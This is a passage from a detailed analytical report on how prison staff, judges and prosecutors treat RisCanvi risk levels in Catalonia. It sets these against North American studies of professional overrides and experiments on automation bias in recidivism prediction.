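Most team members said levels are seldom changed, and some said they never are. Yet all said the level sometimes contradicts the team's view of a prisoner. Several mentioned high levels that were based on old, unchangeable facts, while the team was looking at the person's progress in treatment.

Some staff left such levels unchanged because they attached little importance to them. One educator complained that staff already had enough work and should not spend more time at the computer than in the prison yard. Others misunderstood the purpose of a correction and thought they had no grounds for changing the result if the notes and ratings were correct.

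A psychologist gave a different reason, saying that staff do not know how the algorithm weighs the items, so they can neither explain a level nor question it. Dribia found that the program's screens do not make clear why someone received a particular level. According to its audit, the items with the most weight in the general reoffending formula are uninterrupted time in prison and level of education, but neither was important in the auditors' own machine-learning model. A team that knew this might have a good argument for changing some levels.

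When teams disagree with a high level, they often leave it in place and write a favourable report. A jurist said that if unchangeable facts had pushed a level up, the team explained this in its report and did not change the result. Statistics then count the unchanged level as agreement, even though the team has written that it misrepresents the prisoner. The 95% figure could therefore overstate how often staff agree with the program's result. The 20 interviews can't be used to estimate by how much, because Alemán Aróstegui chose people for their knowledge of the system and did not intend them to be a representative sample.

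Fear of blame also affects decisions on leave. An educator said the team could propose leave for someone with a high level, but the level "slows you down a bit" because people would call the team fools for ignoring it if something went wrong. With sexual offences, an educator said, a high level could be enough to stop staff from taking the chance. Neither comment describes a change to a RisCanvi level, and staff can be cautious about a high level without recording whether they agree with it.

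### What an unchanged level means to other people

The Classification Service can see all the notes and ratings. An official there said that a high risk level does not rule out leave if the team explains how it will manage the risk, and that most refusals happen because the team explained this badly. A psychologist said that the administration sometimes grants shorter leave than the team proposed when the risk level is high.

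Judges usually receive much less information. Teams normally include the levels in their reports without explaining them, and a jurist said they sometimes appear only as "M-M-A-B-A", the Spanish initials for medium, medium, high, low and high. A reader has to know the order of the five outcomes to tell whether the second high level refers to self-harm or reoffending. Officials in the rehabilitation service thought the levels should not go to judges at all, because judges might misread them, but accepted having to supply them on request.

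Two prosecutors whom Alemán Aróstegui interviewed together knew that teams could correct RisCanvi, so they did not accept a favourable report that still contained a high risk level. They usually opposed leave in such cases, and sometimes asked the team to change the level. They suspected that teams were protecting themselves by supporting leave while keeping a warning on file, so that someone else had to take the risk.

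Some teams may well do this, but others keep a high level because they think they cannot change it if the answers are correct, or because they give RisCanvi little attention. The prosecutors' reasoning works only if teams normally change levels they disagree with, and team members' accounts suggest that they do not.

Only one of the three judges in the study knew that teams could change a level. He could not understand why a team would recommend leave without lowering a high level, and thought such a level might have to count regardless of the rest of the report. Another described deciding these cases partly "blind", since a high level is hard to overlook. All three said they weighed the level with everything else and did not treat it as decisive. The supervision judge looked for signs that the team believed in its proposal. He had refused leave when he thought the team was proposing it only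 because the treatment plan had set a date.

Three defence lawyers agreed that a high level does not stop prison teams from proposing leave, but said that judges gave it more weight than the teams did. In their experience, prosecutors mentioned RisCanvi only when it helped their case. One lawyer had asked several times for the team to explain how it had reached a level, but each request was refused on the ground that the report already contained everything. Team members said they did not tell prisoners about RisCanvi, and one educator guessed that 90% of prisoners did not know it existed. Prisoners who do not know about their level cannot point out errors in it, such as the inclusion of another man's escape attempt.

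These accounts help explain why one validator changes levels more often as the levels become more important. A favourable report that includes a high risk level may persuade the Classification Service but still fail in court. If prosecutors object only to the contradiction between the report and the level, changing the level should solve the problem.

Lowering a level does not always stop prosecutors from citing the original high score. Singh and Castillo give examples from a 2026 report in the newspaper Público, but they do not say how many cases there were, and the prosecutors involved may not be the ones whom Alemán Aróstegui interviewed. If the practice is common, a team gains less by changing a level.

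### Other evidence from Spain

In *Explorando las percepciones de jueces y profesionales penitenciarios*, Contreras Román and Pérez Domínguez (2025) studied which uses of AI judges and prison professionals in Spain considered most promising and which obstacles mattered most to them. The study used nominal groups, in which participants first write down their own ideas and the group then ranks them. Drawing on earlier research, Contreras Román and Pérez Domínguez describe the opacity of algorithms as one of the main barriers to trust, and report that professionals in courts and prisons want to know how a system reached its conclusion.

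This fits the psychologist's complaint that she cannot question a risk level without knowing the weights. But the study is about AI in general, and opinions about AI may not apply to RisCanvi, which uses fixed weights that the administration could show to staff. The study was also not designed to count how often anyone departs from a score.

Prisons run by Spain's central government use an older tool from 1995, the TVR (its Spanish initials). It covers only the risk that a prisoner will breach the conditions of the sentence, for example by failing to return from leave, and staff use it only when deciding on leave. RisCanvi covers five outcomes and also shapes the treatment plan. Alemán Aróstegui notes that the TVR has hardly changed in almost 30 years.

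Contreras Román and Pérez Domínguez cite a 2025 analysis in which Fanega and colleagues found that the TVR strongly tended towards false positives. For general reoffending, the full version of RisCanvi mostly produces false negatives. If staff accepted the scores uncritically, prisons using the TVR would keep people inside who would have returned from leave without trouble, while in Catalonia most future reoffenders would not be given a high risk level.

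### Agreement with a tool that misses most reoffenders

The full version's miss rate for general reoffending is 81% when only a high level counts as a warning. If a medium level also counts, Dribia's figure falls to 63%, but the share of non-reoffenders who get a warning rises from 6% to 17%. Under either definition, someone who always agreed with the program would miss most of the people who reoffended.

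Singh and Castillo tested RisCanvi on 1,881 people released in 2019. Within five years, 29% of them (about 545) had committed a new offence that sent them back to prison. RisCanvi missed 84.3% of these reoffenders (about 459). Its predictions were correct for 71.5% of the people released, but predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been correct for about 71%.

Suppose staff changed the level of 5% of these 1,881 people, or 94. The table compares the program's levels with two possible results. In the first, staff raise the levels of 94 people, all of them reoffenders the program had missed. In the second, they raise the levels of 94 people picked at random from everyone the program had not rated high.

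| | Program alone | 94 perfect changes | 94 random changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffenders rated high | 86 | 180 | 111 |
| Reoffenders missed | 459 | 365 | 434 |
| Non-reoffenders rated high | 69 | 69 | 138 |
| Agreement with the program | 100% | 95% | 95% |

Even with perfect changes, staff would still miss 365 of the 545 reoffenders (67%), because they change too few levels to correct most of the program's misses. If staff lowered some of the 94 levels, they would correct even fewer misses, though they might spare some people an unjustified high level.

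Singh and Castillo's preferred alternative takes the lowest score that any of their 78 models gives a prisoner. It would have missed about 170 of the reoffenders. To miss as few by changing RisCanvi's levels, staff would have to raise the risk levels of at least 289 people, or 15% of those released, and be right every time. The alternative catches more reoffenders partly because it predicts reoffending far more often. It would have flagged about 371 people who did not reoffend, compared with RisCanvi's 69.

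A validator may reasonably agree with a low or medium level for a man who has a 25% chance of reoffending, even if he later reoffends. Dribia notes that RisCanvi's cut-offs keep false positives low, which inevitably leaves many false negatives. A validator who accepts this policy will agree with many levels that a simple count of errors would include.

The example also combines figures that cover different periods and outcomes. Camps's estimate dates from about 2021 and covers every outcome, whereas the 459 misses concern general reoffending by people released in 2019. According to Dribia, the current formula for general reoffending came into use in June 2019. Most people released that year had their last assessment six to nine months before release, so their validators had probably never seen the level that Singh and Castillo tested.

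The calculation also reduces RisCanvi's three levels to two. Singh and Castillo's miss rate of 84.3% is close to the 81% Dribia found when only a high level counts as a warning, so the calculation probably treats a medium level as a prediction that the person will not reoffend. If a medium level also counted as a warning and Dribia's miss rate of 63% applied to the 2019 group, the program would have missed about 345 people who reoffended. If 94 changes each corrected one of these misses, about 251 would remain.

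In a proper test, researchers would follow released prisoners whose levels validators had actually changed. They would also need to know how staff responded to each level, since supervision can prevent offences. However, Dribia found that RisCanvi has no access to records of the measures that follow a high rating.

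## Whether overrides make predictions better or worse

Researchers in Canada and the United States have followed large numbers of people whose risk levels staff had changed. Most use the AUC to compare how well the tool's original level and the final level, both recorded in each person's file, predict who reoffends. The people, offences and follow-up period are the same for both levels, so any difference in the AUC comes from the overrides. In most of these studies, the final levels predicted reoffending less accurately than the original ones.

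### How raising levels can weaken a ranking

Suppose a tool rates 60 of 100 people low risk and 40 high risk. Six of the low-risk group (10%) and 14 of the high-risk group (35%) reoffend, which gives an AUC of 0.69. If staff then raise 20 of the 60 low-risk people to high, the effect on predictive accuracy depends on how many of the six who reoffend are among those 20.

| Reoffenders among the 20 people raised | Reoffenders among the 40 left at low | AUC of the final levels |
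|---|---|---|
| 2 (10%) | 4 (10%) | 0.63 |
| 3 (15%) | 3 (7.5%) | 0.66 |
| 4 (20%) | 2 (5%) | 0.69 |
| 6 (30%) | 0 (0%) | 0.75 |

The top row shows the result if staff choose people to raise at random. The AUC falls because 18 of the 20 people they add to the high group do not reoffend. In the row below, staff choose better than chance, and the people they raise reoffend twice as often as those they leave alone. The AUC still falls because people with a 15% risk are now at the same level as people with a 35% risk.

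With two risk levels, moving people from the lower to the higher level improves the AUC only if they reoffend more often than the average for everyone assessed, which is 20% here. An officer can therefore be right that a score understates someone's risk and still make the final levels less accurate by moving the person too far.

### The Canadian studies

Orton, Hogan and Wormith (2021), in *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory*, analysed the records of 40,539 people assessed with Ontario's version of the inventory. The final risk levels, after any overrides, generally predicted reoffending less well than the unadjusted results. Staff overrode the level in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of these overrides raised it. Staff also used overrides at different rates depending on a person's gender, race and current offence.

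Wormith and colleagues (2012) found similar results in an earlier Canadian study of a tool from the same family. According to *Risk Assessment Overrides*, staff changed the risk level of 35.1% of 1,905 people convicted of sexual offences and 15.1% of 24,245 people convicted of other offences. Overall, they raised the level for 14.9% of people and lowered it for 1.6%. The changes made predictions worse on every measure of reoffending. In 2015 the same researchers reported that overrides reduced accuracy for both Aboriginal and non-Aboriginal people. That sample was almost the same size (26,450), so it may largely consist of the same cases and should not count as separate confirmation.

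Overrides can also reduce accuracy where staff lower more risk levels than they raise. Guay and Parent (2018) studied 3,646 Canadians on probation or released from custody. Staff changed only 237 levels (6.5%), and lowered 144 of them. Among these 237 people, the AUC was lower for the final levels than for the original ones.

The use of overrides varied widely between two studies of young people. Schmidt and colleagues (2016) found that Canadian staff overrode the level of 74% of young people who had committed sexual offences and 41.6% of those who had committed other offences. Every override raised the level, and predictions of violent, non-violent and sexual reoffending all became less accurate. When staff change about three-quarters of levels, the tool no longer really sets a default. In Ohio, staff changed only 7% of levels in McCafferty's sample of 11,008, although the rate differed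 between counties. The original levels were again the stronger predictors, but *Risk Assessment Overrides* reports that the difference was not statistically significant. With so few levels changed, even poor overrides could reduce overall accuracy only slightly.

### Policy and discretion in US federal probation

*Risk Assessment Overrides* covers 259,571 people under federal supervision, whom officers first assessed between August 2012 and July 2017. The officers used the Post Conviction Risk Assessment, which has 15 items and four risk levels: low, low/moderate, moderate and high. They changed the risk level of 27,480 people (10.6%), nearly always upwards. The researchers checked whether each person had a new arrest within two years, leaving out arrests for breaking the rules of supervision.

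The study's main advantage is that it separates two kinds of override. Federal policy let officers use a policy override to change the level of anyone in certain categories: people convicted of sexual offences, persistently violent people, people with severe mental illness, and young people with long criminal records. To change a level for any other reason, officers needed what the researchers call a discretionary override, which required a full written justification. A supervisor had to approve both kinds.

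| Type of override | People | AUC of the tool's level | AUC of the final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy, sexual offences | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Policy, other | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Discretionary | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

These figures cover only the people whose risk level changed. The loss of predictive accuracy across the whole caseload would be smaller, because almost 90% of people kept the level the tool assigned.

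The policy on sexual offences explains much of the drop from 0.67 to 0.56 for all overrides. Officers moved 93% of the people it covered to high. When nearly everyone in a group has the same level, the AUC within the group must be close to 0.5, whether or not they belong at that level. The arrest rates are more informative. Only 13.8% of the people whom officers moved to high under this policy had a new arrest, compared with roughly 37% of similar people whom the tool itself rated high, judging by the study's regression coefficients. Before the overrides, the tool had separated the group quite well, with new arrests for 6.5% of those rated low, 16.2% of those rated low/moderate and 25% of those rated moderate.

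The policy can be defended on the grounds that officers were worried about sexual offences, whereas the study counted arrests for any offence. A man with a low overall risk of arrest may still need close supervision because of the offence he might commit. But his new level then does not predict arrest, and it will mislead anyone who reads it as a prediction. Schmidt and colleagues found a loss of accuracy for sexual reoffending too, so the choice of outcome is not the whole problem.

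The federal service has since changed its policy, and officers must now complete a thorough background investigation before they assign a supervision level to people convicted of sexual offences. Other research had found that the tool works for people with these convictions, and that those supervised by the service are often arrested less than its average client.

Policy overrides are weak evidence of how well officers judge individuals, because they mainly apply a rule about a category. Discretionary overrides are a better test, and they also made predictions worse, though by much less than policy overrides did.

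### Whether officers picked the right people

The researchers matched people who had an override with people who did not but who were similar in score, age, sex and ethnicity and lived in the same districts. The table below covers only discretionary overrides and shows how many people in each group had a new arrest. The figures in the last column are approximate because they are calculated from the rounded coefficients of the study's regression.

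| Level | Officer changed the level: grouped by the tool's level | Officer changed the level: grouped by the final level | Matched people who kept the tool's level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% | 6.5% |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% | 17% |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% | 27% |
| High | 18.8% (32 people) | 21.7% | 37% |

At the three lower risk levels, people with an override were slightly more likely to have a new arrest than people without one. Among those whom the tool rated low/moderate, for example, 20.6% of people with an override had a new arrest, compared with about 17% of those without. Officers seem to have noticed some risk that the tool missed, but not much. A study of 58,524 earlier federal assessments, which combined policy and discretionary overrides, found no clear difference of this kind.

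The size of the changes was the larger problem. Almost everyone officers moved to low/moderate had started at low. Of these people, 7.6% had a new arrest. That is about one percentage point more than among matched people who stayed at low, but less than half the rate among others at low/moderate. This resembles the second row of the invented example, in which staff pick somewhat riskier people but move them too far.

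*Risk Assessment Overrides* draws a harsher conclusion, that the officers' fears did not come true. It reports that the odds of a new arrest were about 60% lower for people with overrides than for "similarly situated" people without them. But that regression compares people at the same final level, so it shows only that someone whom an officer moved up to moderate is less likely to be arrested than someone who scored moderate. Showing that officers picked safer people would require comparing people with the same score.

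The few downward changes look better. Officers lowered the risk level of about 250 people, 175 of them to low, mostly from low/moderate. About 17 of the 175 (9.7%) had a new arrest, compared with about 17% of matched people who stayed at low/moderate. This fits the preliminary evidence Helmus cites in favour of lowering levels, but 17 arrests are too few to prove much. In Guay and Parent's study, accuracy still fell despite the downward changes.

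The officers' written reasons help explain why upward changes added so little. Drug or alcohol problems were the most common reason, given in 25.1% of the discretionary overrides whose explanations the researchers coded. Mental health problems came next (14.2%), followed by failure to comply with supervision and a history of violence (12.4% each). Over half the reasons concerned things the tool already measures, such as drug use, criminal record and employment. These officers may have thought the tool gave too little weight to a serious addiction, but raising someone a whole level gives the addiction much more weight.

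Some of the reasons had nothing to do with risk. Officers raised people's risk levels because those people had to wear a monitoring device or pay restitution, which makes more work for the officer. If someone whose level was raised for this reason stays out of trouble, the direct test counts the change as a failed prediction, even though the officer wasn't making one. *Betting Against the Odds*, a study of 15,744 people in Quebec, reaches a related conclusion. Overrides there were rare and clustered in a few combinations of circumstances, which the researchers attribute to a perceived gap between predicting risk and managing it.

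Despite its results, *Risk Assessment Overrides* does not recommend banning overrides. Officers who could not change a risk level might supervise people more strictly than the level calls for, or adjust the scores on individual items instead, which leaves researchers no original level to compare with the adjusted one.

### When supervision changes the outcome

A higher risk level usually brings closer supervision, which can change the outcome researchers are trying to predict. Suppose an officer raises a man from medium to high because his risk is 40%, while others at medium have a risk of 30%. If weekly appointments and a treatment programme cut his risk to 30%, he will look no more dangerous than the people left at medium, and researchers will wrongly conclude that the override did not improve the prediction.

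Closer supervision can make an override look more accurate than it is. An officer who sees someone every week is more likely to find out about a new offence than one who sees the person every two months. If this leads to more arrests, people whose risk level was raised by staff will seem riskier than they are.

*Risk Assessment Overrides* argues that effective supervision does not explain its results, because 15% of people with overrides had a new arrest whether grouped by original or final risk level. This argument fails because both groupings contain the same 27,480 people, so their overall rates must match. If supervision had halved the arrest rate from 30% to 15%, both groupings would still show 15%.

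In *Striking a Balance*, Assamidanov and Powell (2023) tried to measure the effect of supervision directly by studying people released on parole in Georgia between 2013 and 2015. The state's algorithm gives each person a score from 1 to 10. Scores up to 5 lead to standard supervision, 6 to 8 to high supervision, and 9 or 10 to specialised supervision. The researchers focused on 8,352 people with scores of 5, 6, 8 or 9, the scores on either side of a cutoff. Officers had raised the supervision level of 1,254 of them (15%) and lowered that of 941 (11%).

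Of the people whose level officers had raised, 55% were arrested again within three years, compared with 62% of those who kept the algorithm's level. After adjusting for differences in background, the gap was 5.2 to 8 percentage points. Lowering someone's level made no significant difference to rearrests. Assamidanov and Powell conclude that stricter supervision prevented offences and that officers could relax supervision for some people without increasing arrests.

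They also argue that the benefit of raising risk levels may be larger than it appears from the figures. Officers tended to raise people with more violent histories, who should have been more likely to reoffend, yet these people had fewer arrests. But they were also older and had fewer earlier arrests for drug and property offences. On average they had 1.26 previous drug arrests, against 1.89 for people who kept the algorithm's level. They may have been less likely to be arrested at all, but more likely to have done something violent if they were.

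The gap of 5 to 8 points could come from supervision, from the officers' selection of people for overrides, or from both. Assamidanov and Powell describe the assignment of officers to parolees as random, which would allow a fair comparison between the caseloads of strict and lenient officers. Their main regression instead compares people who had an override with people who did not. Officers decided who was in each group, and assigning officers at random does not make their decisions random.

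Even so, the Georgia figures help to show how much of the difference in risk supervision might hide. An 8-point fall from 62% is a reduction of about 13%. If closer supervision reduced new arrests by the same proportion among the federal clients whom officers raised from low/moderate, about 24% of them would have had a new arrest without it, instead of 20.6%. The gap between them and the matched people who stayed at low/moderate would then be about 7 points instead of 3 or 4. Federal officers may have been better at spotting risky people than the raw rates suggest.

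Supervision is a much weaker explanation for the evidence that overrides moved people too far. Someone whom an officer raises to low/moderate should get roughly the same supervision as someone who scored low/moderate. Yet 7.6% of those raised to that level were arrested, compared with about 17% of those who scored there. Unless officers gave the people they raised far more attention than others at the same level, most of that gap must reflect a difference in risk.

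### A second tool in place of an override

Hanson and colleagues (2007) tested a more structured way to use officers' knowledge. Their Dynamic Supervision Project covered 997 men under community supervision for sexual offences in Canada, Alaska and Iowa. Trained officers scored the men on Static-99, which uses fixed facts, and Stable-2000, which covers characteristics that can change. A later analysis followed 768 men, assessed by 139 officers, for an average of seven years. Professional overrides of the Static-99 scores did not improve predictions.

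Stable-2000 had an AUC of 0.64 for sexual reoffending, but it did not significantly improve on Static-99 alone. A revised version, STABLE-2007, did add to the predictions of the fixed-fact scales. Officers' information about the men improved the prediction when they answered set questions and a formula weighed the answers, but not when they changed the result as they saw fit.

This supports the proposal by Dawes and colleagues to add a professional's extra knowledge to the formula. The officers' overrides may still have contained useful information, since some may have rested on facts that neither tool covers. The second tool's advantage may also be smaller elsewhere. Public Safety Canada's *Supervising sexual offenders in the community* recommends routine use of the measures developed in the project, but also calls for further research to replicate the findings.

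### How far the results apply in Europe

*The Use of the Youth Level of Service/Case Management Inventory in Scotland* examined more than 1,100 assessments made with a youth tool from the same family as Ontario's. The tool predicted reoffending well for both sexes, but professional overrides often reduced its accuracy. The problem therefore isn't limited to North American staff, although this study of young people cannot show whether it also occurs in adult probation or prisons.

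The Scottish study also found that the tool was not very accurate for people outside the 12 to 17 age range it was designed for. A social worker therefore has a sound reason to distrust an 18-year-old's score, even without special insight into the person. But the social worker cannot tell from this reason alone whether to raise or lower the score.

Two of the North American findings should apply in any country. Moving people into a higher risk group makes the ranking less accurate if their risk is far below that of the group, and counting a drug problem twice is a mistake. The amount of accuracy lost is harder to generalise, because it depends on where a tool's cut-offs lie.

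Raising people's risk levels without good reason does little harm to RisCanvi's AUC, because the tool rates so few people high that the rest are close to average. Of the released prisoners Singh and Castillo studied, 29% reoffended, compared with about 27% of those RisCanvi had not rated high. If all the levels below high are treated as one, a validator who raises people to high improves the AUC as long as more than 29% of them reoffend. Even the 94 random changes in the earlier Catalan example would lower the AUC only from 0.553 to 0.550. In the US federal service, people whom the tool rated low had an arrest rate of around 7%, against 19% for everyone, so raising them without good reason did much more harm.

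A Catalan validator who raises risk levels therefore needs only slightly better judgement than chance to improve the ranking. However, those 94 random changes also doubled the number of non-reoffenders rated high, a harm to prisoners that the AUC does not show.

The validator who raised levels to make treatment available was acting much like a US officer using a policy override, so her changes would be weak evidence of how well she predicts. A prisoner whose level goes up may also lose the chance of leave or parole, which limits his opportunities to reoffend far more than extra appointments would. Researchers would therefore have to start the follow-up at release and allow for how long each person had been held.

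Researchers cannot run the usual direct test in England and Wales, because there is no default risk level for staff to change. They could instead compare people with nearly the same CSRP score, to see whether those whom staff rated high committed more serious offences than those rated medium. Any difference would show what the staff rating adds to the score, once researchers had allowed for the closer supervision of people rated high.

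Such a study would need many people, because with a serious reoffending rate of 1.6% over two years, a sample of 10,000 would include only about 160 cases, spread across all the bands and ratings. The CSRP is also too new to have two-year results before February 2028.

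## What experiments show about automation bias

An experiment can separate deference to a score from independent agreement by recording a person's estimate, showing them the score, and then letting them revise the estimate. Suppose an officer puts a man's risk at 20%, sees a score of 60% and changes her estimate to 40%. She has moved halfway to the score. A colleague who wrote 60% before seeing the score agrees with it but was not influenced by it.

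To demonstrate automation bias, researchers need cases in which the score is wrong and the person could have noticed. Adjusting a prediction towards a score is not enough to show bias, because an officer should do so if the score is usually more accurate than she is. But someone who moves halfway towards every score, right or wrong, is not checking any of them, even if her predictions improve because most of the scores are good.

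### An experiment with RisCanvi users

Portela, Castillo and colleagues (2024) studied the recidivism predictions of 609 people in *A comparative user study of human predictions in algorithm-supported recidivism risk assessment*. They recruited 541 residents of Catalonia through a crowdsourcing website and chose the other 68 for their expertise. Of the 68, 25 studied or worked in data science, and 43 had a background in fields such as criminology, psychology or prison work. Those 43 included 39 professionals recruited through the Catalan justice department.

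The participants used a machine learning version of RisCanvi instead of the official formula. The researchers had built it from 597 past cases to predict whether someone would return to prison for a violent offence within two years. It used the same 23 items as RisCanvi's scale for violent reoffending, plus age, gender and nationality. Its AUC was 0.76, against 0.72 for the official scale, whose weights experts had chosen.

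Each participant practised on three cases, learning the outcome after each, and then assessed 11 more without feedback. For each case, they read the answers to the 23 items, chose a level of risk and said how confident they were. Most then saw the algorithm's prediction next to their own and could change their answer. A control group of crowd workers made one prediction per case without seeing the algorithm's.

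The experts on crime and prisons revised 37% of their predictions, crowd workers about 26% and data scientists 13%. The higher rate does not mean that the experts on crime and prisons were the most deferential, because the recruited experts' first estimates were overall further from the algorithm's than the crowd workers' were, so they had more to reconsider. A revision rate also counts a change from 40% to 38% the same as a change from 40% to 80%.

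### Whether people beat the algorithm

The experts' average AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.71 after they saw the algorithm's predictions. Three of the 11 people in the test cases had returned to prison and eight had not, which makes 24 pairs of one reoffender and one non-reoffender. The average expert ranked about 15 of these pairs correctly at first and 17 after revising. The algorithm alone had an AUC of 0.75, or 18 pairs, so on average the experts would have done better by copying its predictions.

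The table below gives the average AUC before and after participants saw the algorithm's prediction. Some participants used a percentage scale, and others used a score from 0 to 10 that compared the person being assessed with other prisoners.

| Group (number of people) | Percentage scale | Comparative scale |
|---|---|---|
| Crowd workers, second round (129) | 0.58 → 0.67 | 0.61 → 0.62 |
| Crowd workers, third round (131) | 0.59 → 0.67 | 0.64 → 0.66 |
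| Data science students (14) | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.59 → 0.67 |
| Data science professionals (11) | 0.74 → 0.73 | 0.67 → 0.72 |
| Criminology students (4) | 0.77 → 0.83 | 0.75 → 0.73 |
| Justice professionals, main group (25) | 0.64 → 0.77 | 0.64 → 0.67 |
| Justice professionals, later group (14) | 0.55 → 0.70 | 0.56 → 0.59 |

Only two results after revision are above the algorithm's 0.75. One comes from the criminology students, of whom there were only four across both scales. The other comes from the justice professionals in the main group who used percentages. They scored 0.77, about half a pair more than the algorithm. Those who used the comparative scale scored only 0.67, and the later group did worse on both scales. With groups this small, one or two could easily beat the algorithm by chance, so the experiment does not show that professionals who are free to overrule the algorithm predict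 better than it does.

It is also weak evidence that they predict worse. In the first round, which involved only crowd workers, the algorithm's AUC on the test cases was 0.61, well below its usual performance. The crowd workers who saw its predictions finished level with it, at 0.61 to 0.62. Portela and colleagues then replaced two cases, which raised the algorithm's AUC to 0.75. If replacing two cases changes the AUC this much, 11 cases are too few to show whether people or the algorithm predict better. Recruiting more participants would not help, because they would all be judging the same three reoffenders.

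The paper's count of the algorithm's right and wrong predictions does not resolve this. It adds up to 12 cases instead of 11, and shows the algorithm flagging one of the three reoffenders and six of the nine other people. A ranking that produced those errors could not have an AUC above 0.56, so the column headings may be swapped.

### How much of the gain came from the algorithm

In the second round, the crowd workers who would see the algorithm's prediction had an AUC of 0.58 or 0.61 on their first answers, depending on the scale, compared with 0.65 for the control group. Portela and colleagues suggest that people may have put less effort into a first answer that they expected to revise. After revising, the group using the percentage scale reached 0.67, slightly above the control group, and the group using the other scale reached 0.62, below it. The control group had only 17 people, so these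 differences are uncertain.

The experts had no control group of their own, so some of their rise from 0.64 to 0.71 may have come from effort they had held back at first, or from looking at the case again. A better design would include a control group of professionals who reconsider each case without seeing a score.

The revision rates may understate the algorithm's influence, because even participants' first estimates moved closer to its predictions as they worked through the cases. Someone who has learned what an algorithm usually predicts has less to revise. After years of using RisCanvi, a validator might likewise reach the tool's risk level before seeing it, because she has learned to weigh the facts as the tool does.

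The number of cases participants had already assessed had more effect on how far they changed their answers than whether the algorithm's prediction was too low, about right or too high. This suggests that participants were not good at telling the algorithm's better predictions from its worse ones, which is consistent with automation bias.

However, the professionals had little to check the predictions against. They saw the same 23 answers as the algorithm, with no interview or case notes, so they could not discover a fact missing from those answers, such as a recent stroke. The cases were also semi-synthetic. To protect prisoners' privacy, the researchers mixed answers from people with similar histories and risk levels, so no outcome belonged to a real person with exactly the answers shown. Because the exercise was online and nobody's leave or parole depended on it, the professionals could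 not harm anyone by accepting a bad score or be blamed for what happened after they rejected a good one.

### Offsetting one item against another

The researchers also held online focus groups with 13 of the participants, six of whom worked with the justice department. These professionals said that in real assessments they sometimes "compensate" a higher rating on one item with a lower rating on another, so that the final score matches what they think is right for the person. This item-level adjustment fits the account of the Catalan validator who told Alemán Aróstegui that she tries altering the notes and ratings before she changes a level directly.

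The professionals said they worked this way partly because RisCanvi's items allow only yes, maybe or no, which they thought too crude to describe a real prisoner. The psychologists among them also worried that judges might discard a professional's report in favour of the tool's result. If a team overrides a high level, a judge or prosecutor may still find the original and cite it, whereas changing two answers so that the program produces a medium level leaves no contradiction to find.

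Recorded agreement can greatly overstate how often staff defer to the tool, because it includes cases where they adjusted the answers to get the risk level they wanted. If staff accepted the tool's first result in 75 of 100 assessments, adjusted the answers in 20, and overrode the level in 5, the recorded agreement rate would be 95%, even though they departed from the first result in 25 cases. The share of assessments adjusted this way in Catalonia is unknown, and six professionals in a focus group are too few to estimate it.

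When staff adjust answers, they also distort comparisons between the tool's accuracy and their own. Researchers who compare the level the program calculated with the final level treat the calculated level as the tool's own prediction, but it may already reflect staff opinion. If staff adjust answers wisely, the tool appears more accurate than it would be without their adjustments.

The main experiment could not detect any of this, because it fixed the answers and let people change only their overall prediction. Several professionals said they missed being able to question the items. A prison service could measure the practice by randomly assigning teams to two groups and giving both groups the same files. One group could change its answers after seeing the risk level, while the other would have to lock its answers first. If 12% of the levels were high in the first group and 18% in the second,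 the difference would show how far staff had lowered levels by changing answers. Upward and downward changes could cancel out, so researchers would also have to compare the answers file by file.

One focus group participant said that personal bias affects the ratings too, since some professionals are more punitive and others more protective. Colleagues agreed, and most of the professionals wanted teams to review each other's ratings. Such reviews might make it harder to adjust the answers, but a team that shares a view of the prisoner can also adjust them together.

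### Distrust and lack of interest

People can also be too reluctant to rely on an algorithm. Psychologists call this reluctance algorithm aversion. For example, people may stop using an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake, even though it is more accurate than they are. Portela and colleagues asked participants how much of the decision they would leave to a computer, on a scale from 1 (none) to 5 (all of it). Most groups that saw the algorithm's predictions wanted slightly less automation afterwards. The later group of 14 justice professionals wanted more, with their average rising from 3.0 to 3.3 or 3.5 depending on the scale they had used. They reported the most experience with risk tools, so familiarity may reduce aversion, but the group is very small.

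The focus groups suggest that the professionals used the algorithm selectively. They said they slowed down and thought again when its prediction was far from their own. Sometimes they moved towards it, but they kept their first estimate when they felt confident. This is sensible if their more confident estimates are also more accurate. The data scientists said they simply moved halfway towards the algorithm's prediction, which is hard to reconcile with their revising only 13% of predictions.

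Experiments have also found that lay people make limited use of algorithmic advice. Grgić-Hlača, Engel and Gummadi gave participants descriptions of American defendants and studied how machine advice changed their bail decisions. *Man and Machine*, a review by Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026), reports that participants changed their predictions in 7% of cases. The review also covers an experiment by Green and Chen, in which people who received advice predicted better than a control group but significantly worse than the algorithm. The experts in the Catalan experiment showed much the same pattern.

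Dyevre and Shahvaroughi also describe the first randomised field trial with judges, which tested an American pretrial tool called the Public Safety Assessment on a sample of 1,891. Judges who received the tool's recommendation followed it 70% of the time. But false positives and false negatives for reoffending did not differ significantly between these judges and those who did not receive it. The 70% figure does not measure deference, because the judges might have made many of the same decisions without the recommendation.

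The review concludes that the available evidence does not suggest over-reliance. It cites a study of sentencing in Virginia in which a risk tool's influence fell over time. This is some evidence against the claim that people in criminal justice inevitably end up approving whatever the computer produces. Nearly all the evidence comes from American courts, though, where judges also consider punishment and deterrence. A Catalan validator only confirms or changes a risk level, often without meeting the prisoner, and may be more inclined to accept it.

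Professionals may ignore a tool for reasons other than distrust. *Ghosting the Machine* (Pruss, 2023) draws on interviews with 15 criminal court judges in Pennsylvania, along with probation officers and staff of the state's sentencing commission. The judges overwhelmingly ignored a new sentencing tool, and even strong supporters of risk assessment criticised it. After years of public opposition, the commission had reduced what judges saw to a small box reading "Additional Information" for people at low or high risk and "NA" for everyone else. The first message suggested ordering a background report, but each county already had its own habits about when to order one. Judges had also received poor information about the tool. Pruss attributes the tool's failure to these organisational problems rather than a fear of algorithms, so training judges to trust it would probably have changed little.

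People may also follow a tool for some defendants and not for others. Pruss cites research from Kentucky in which judges ignored recommendations for leniency more often for Black defendants than for similar white defendants. An average compliance rate would not show this difference. Experimenters could test for it by giving officers the same file and score under different names.

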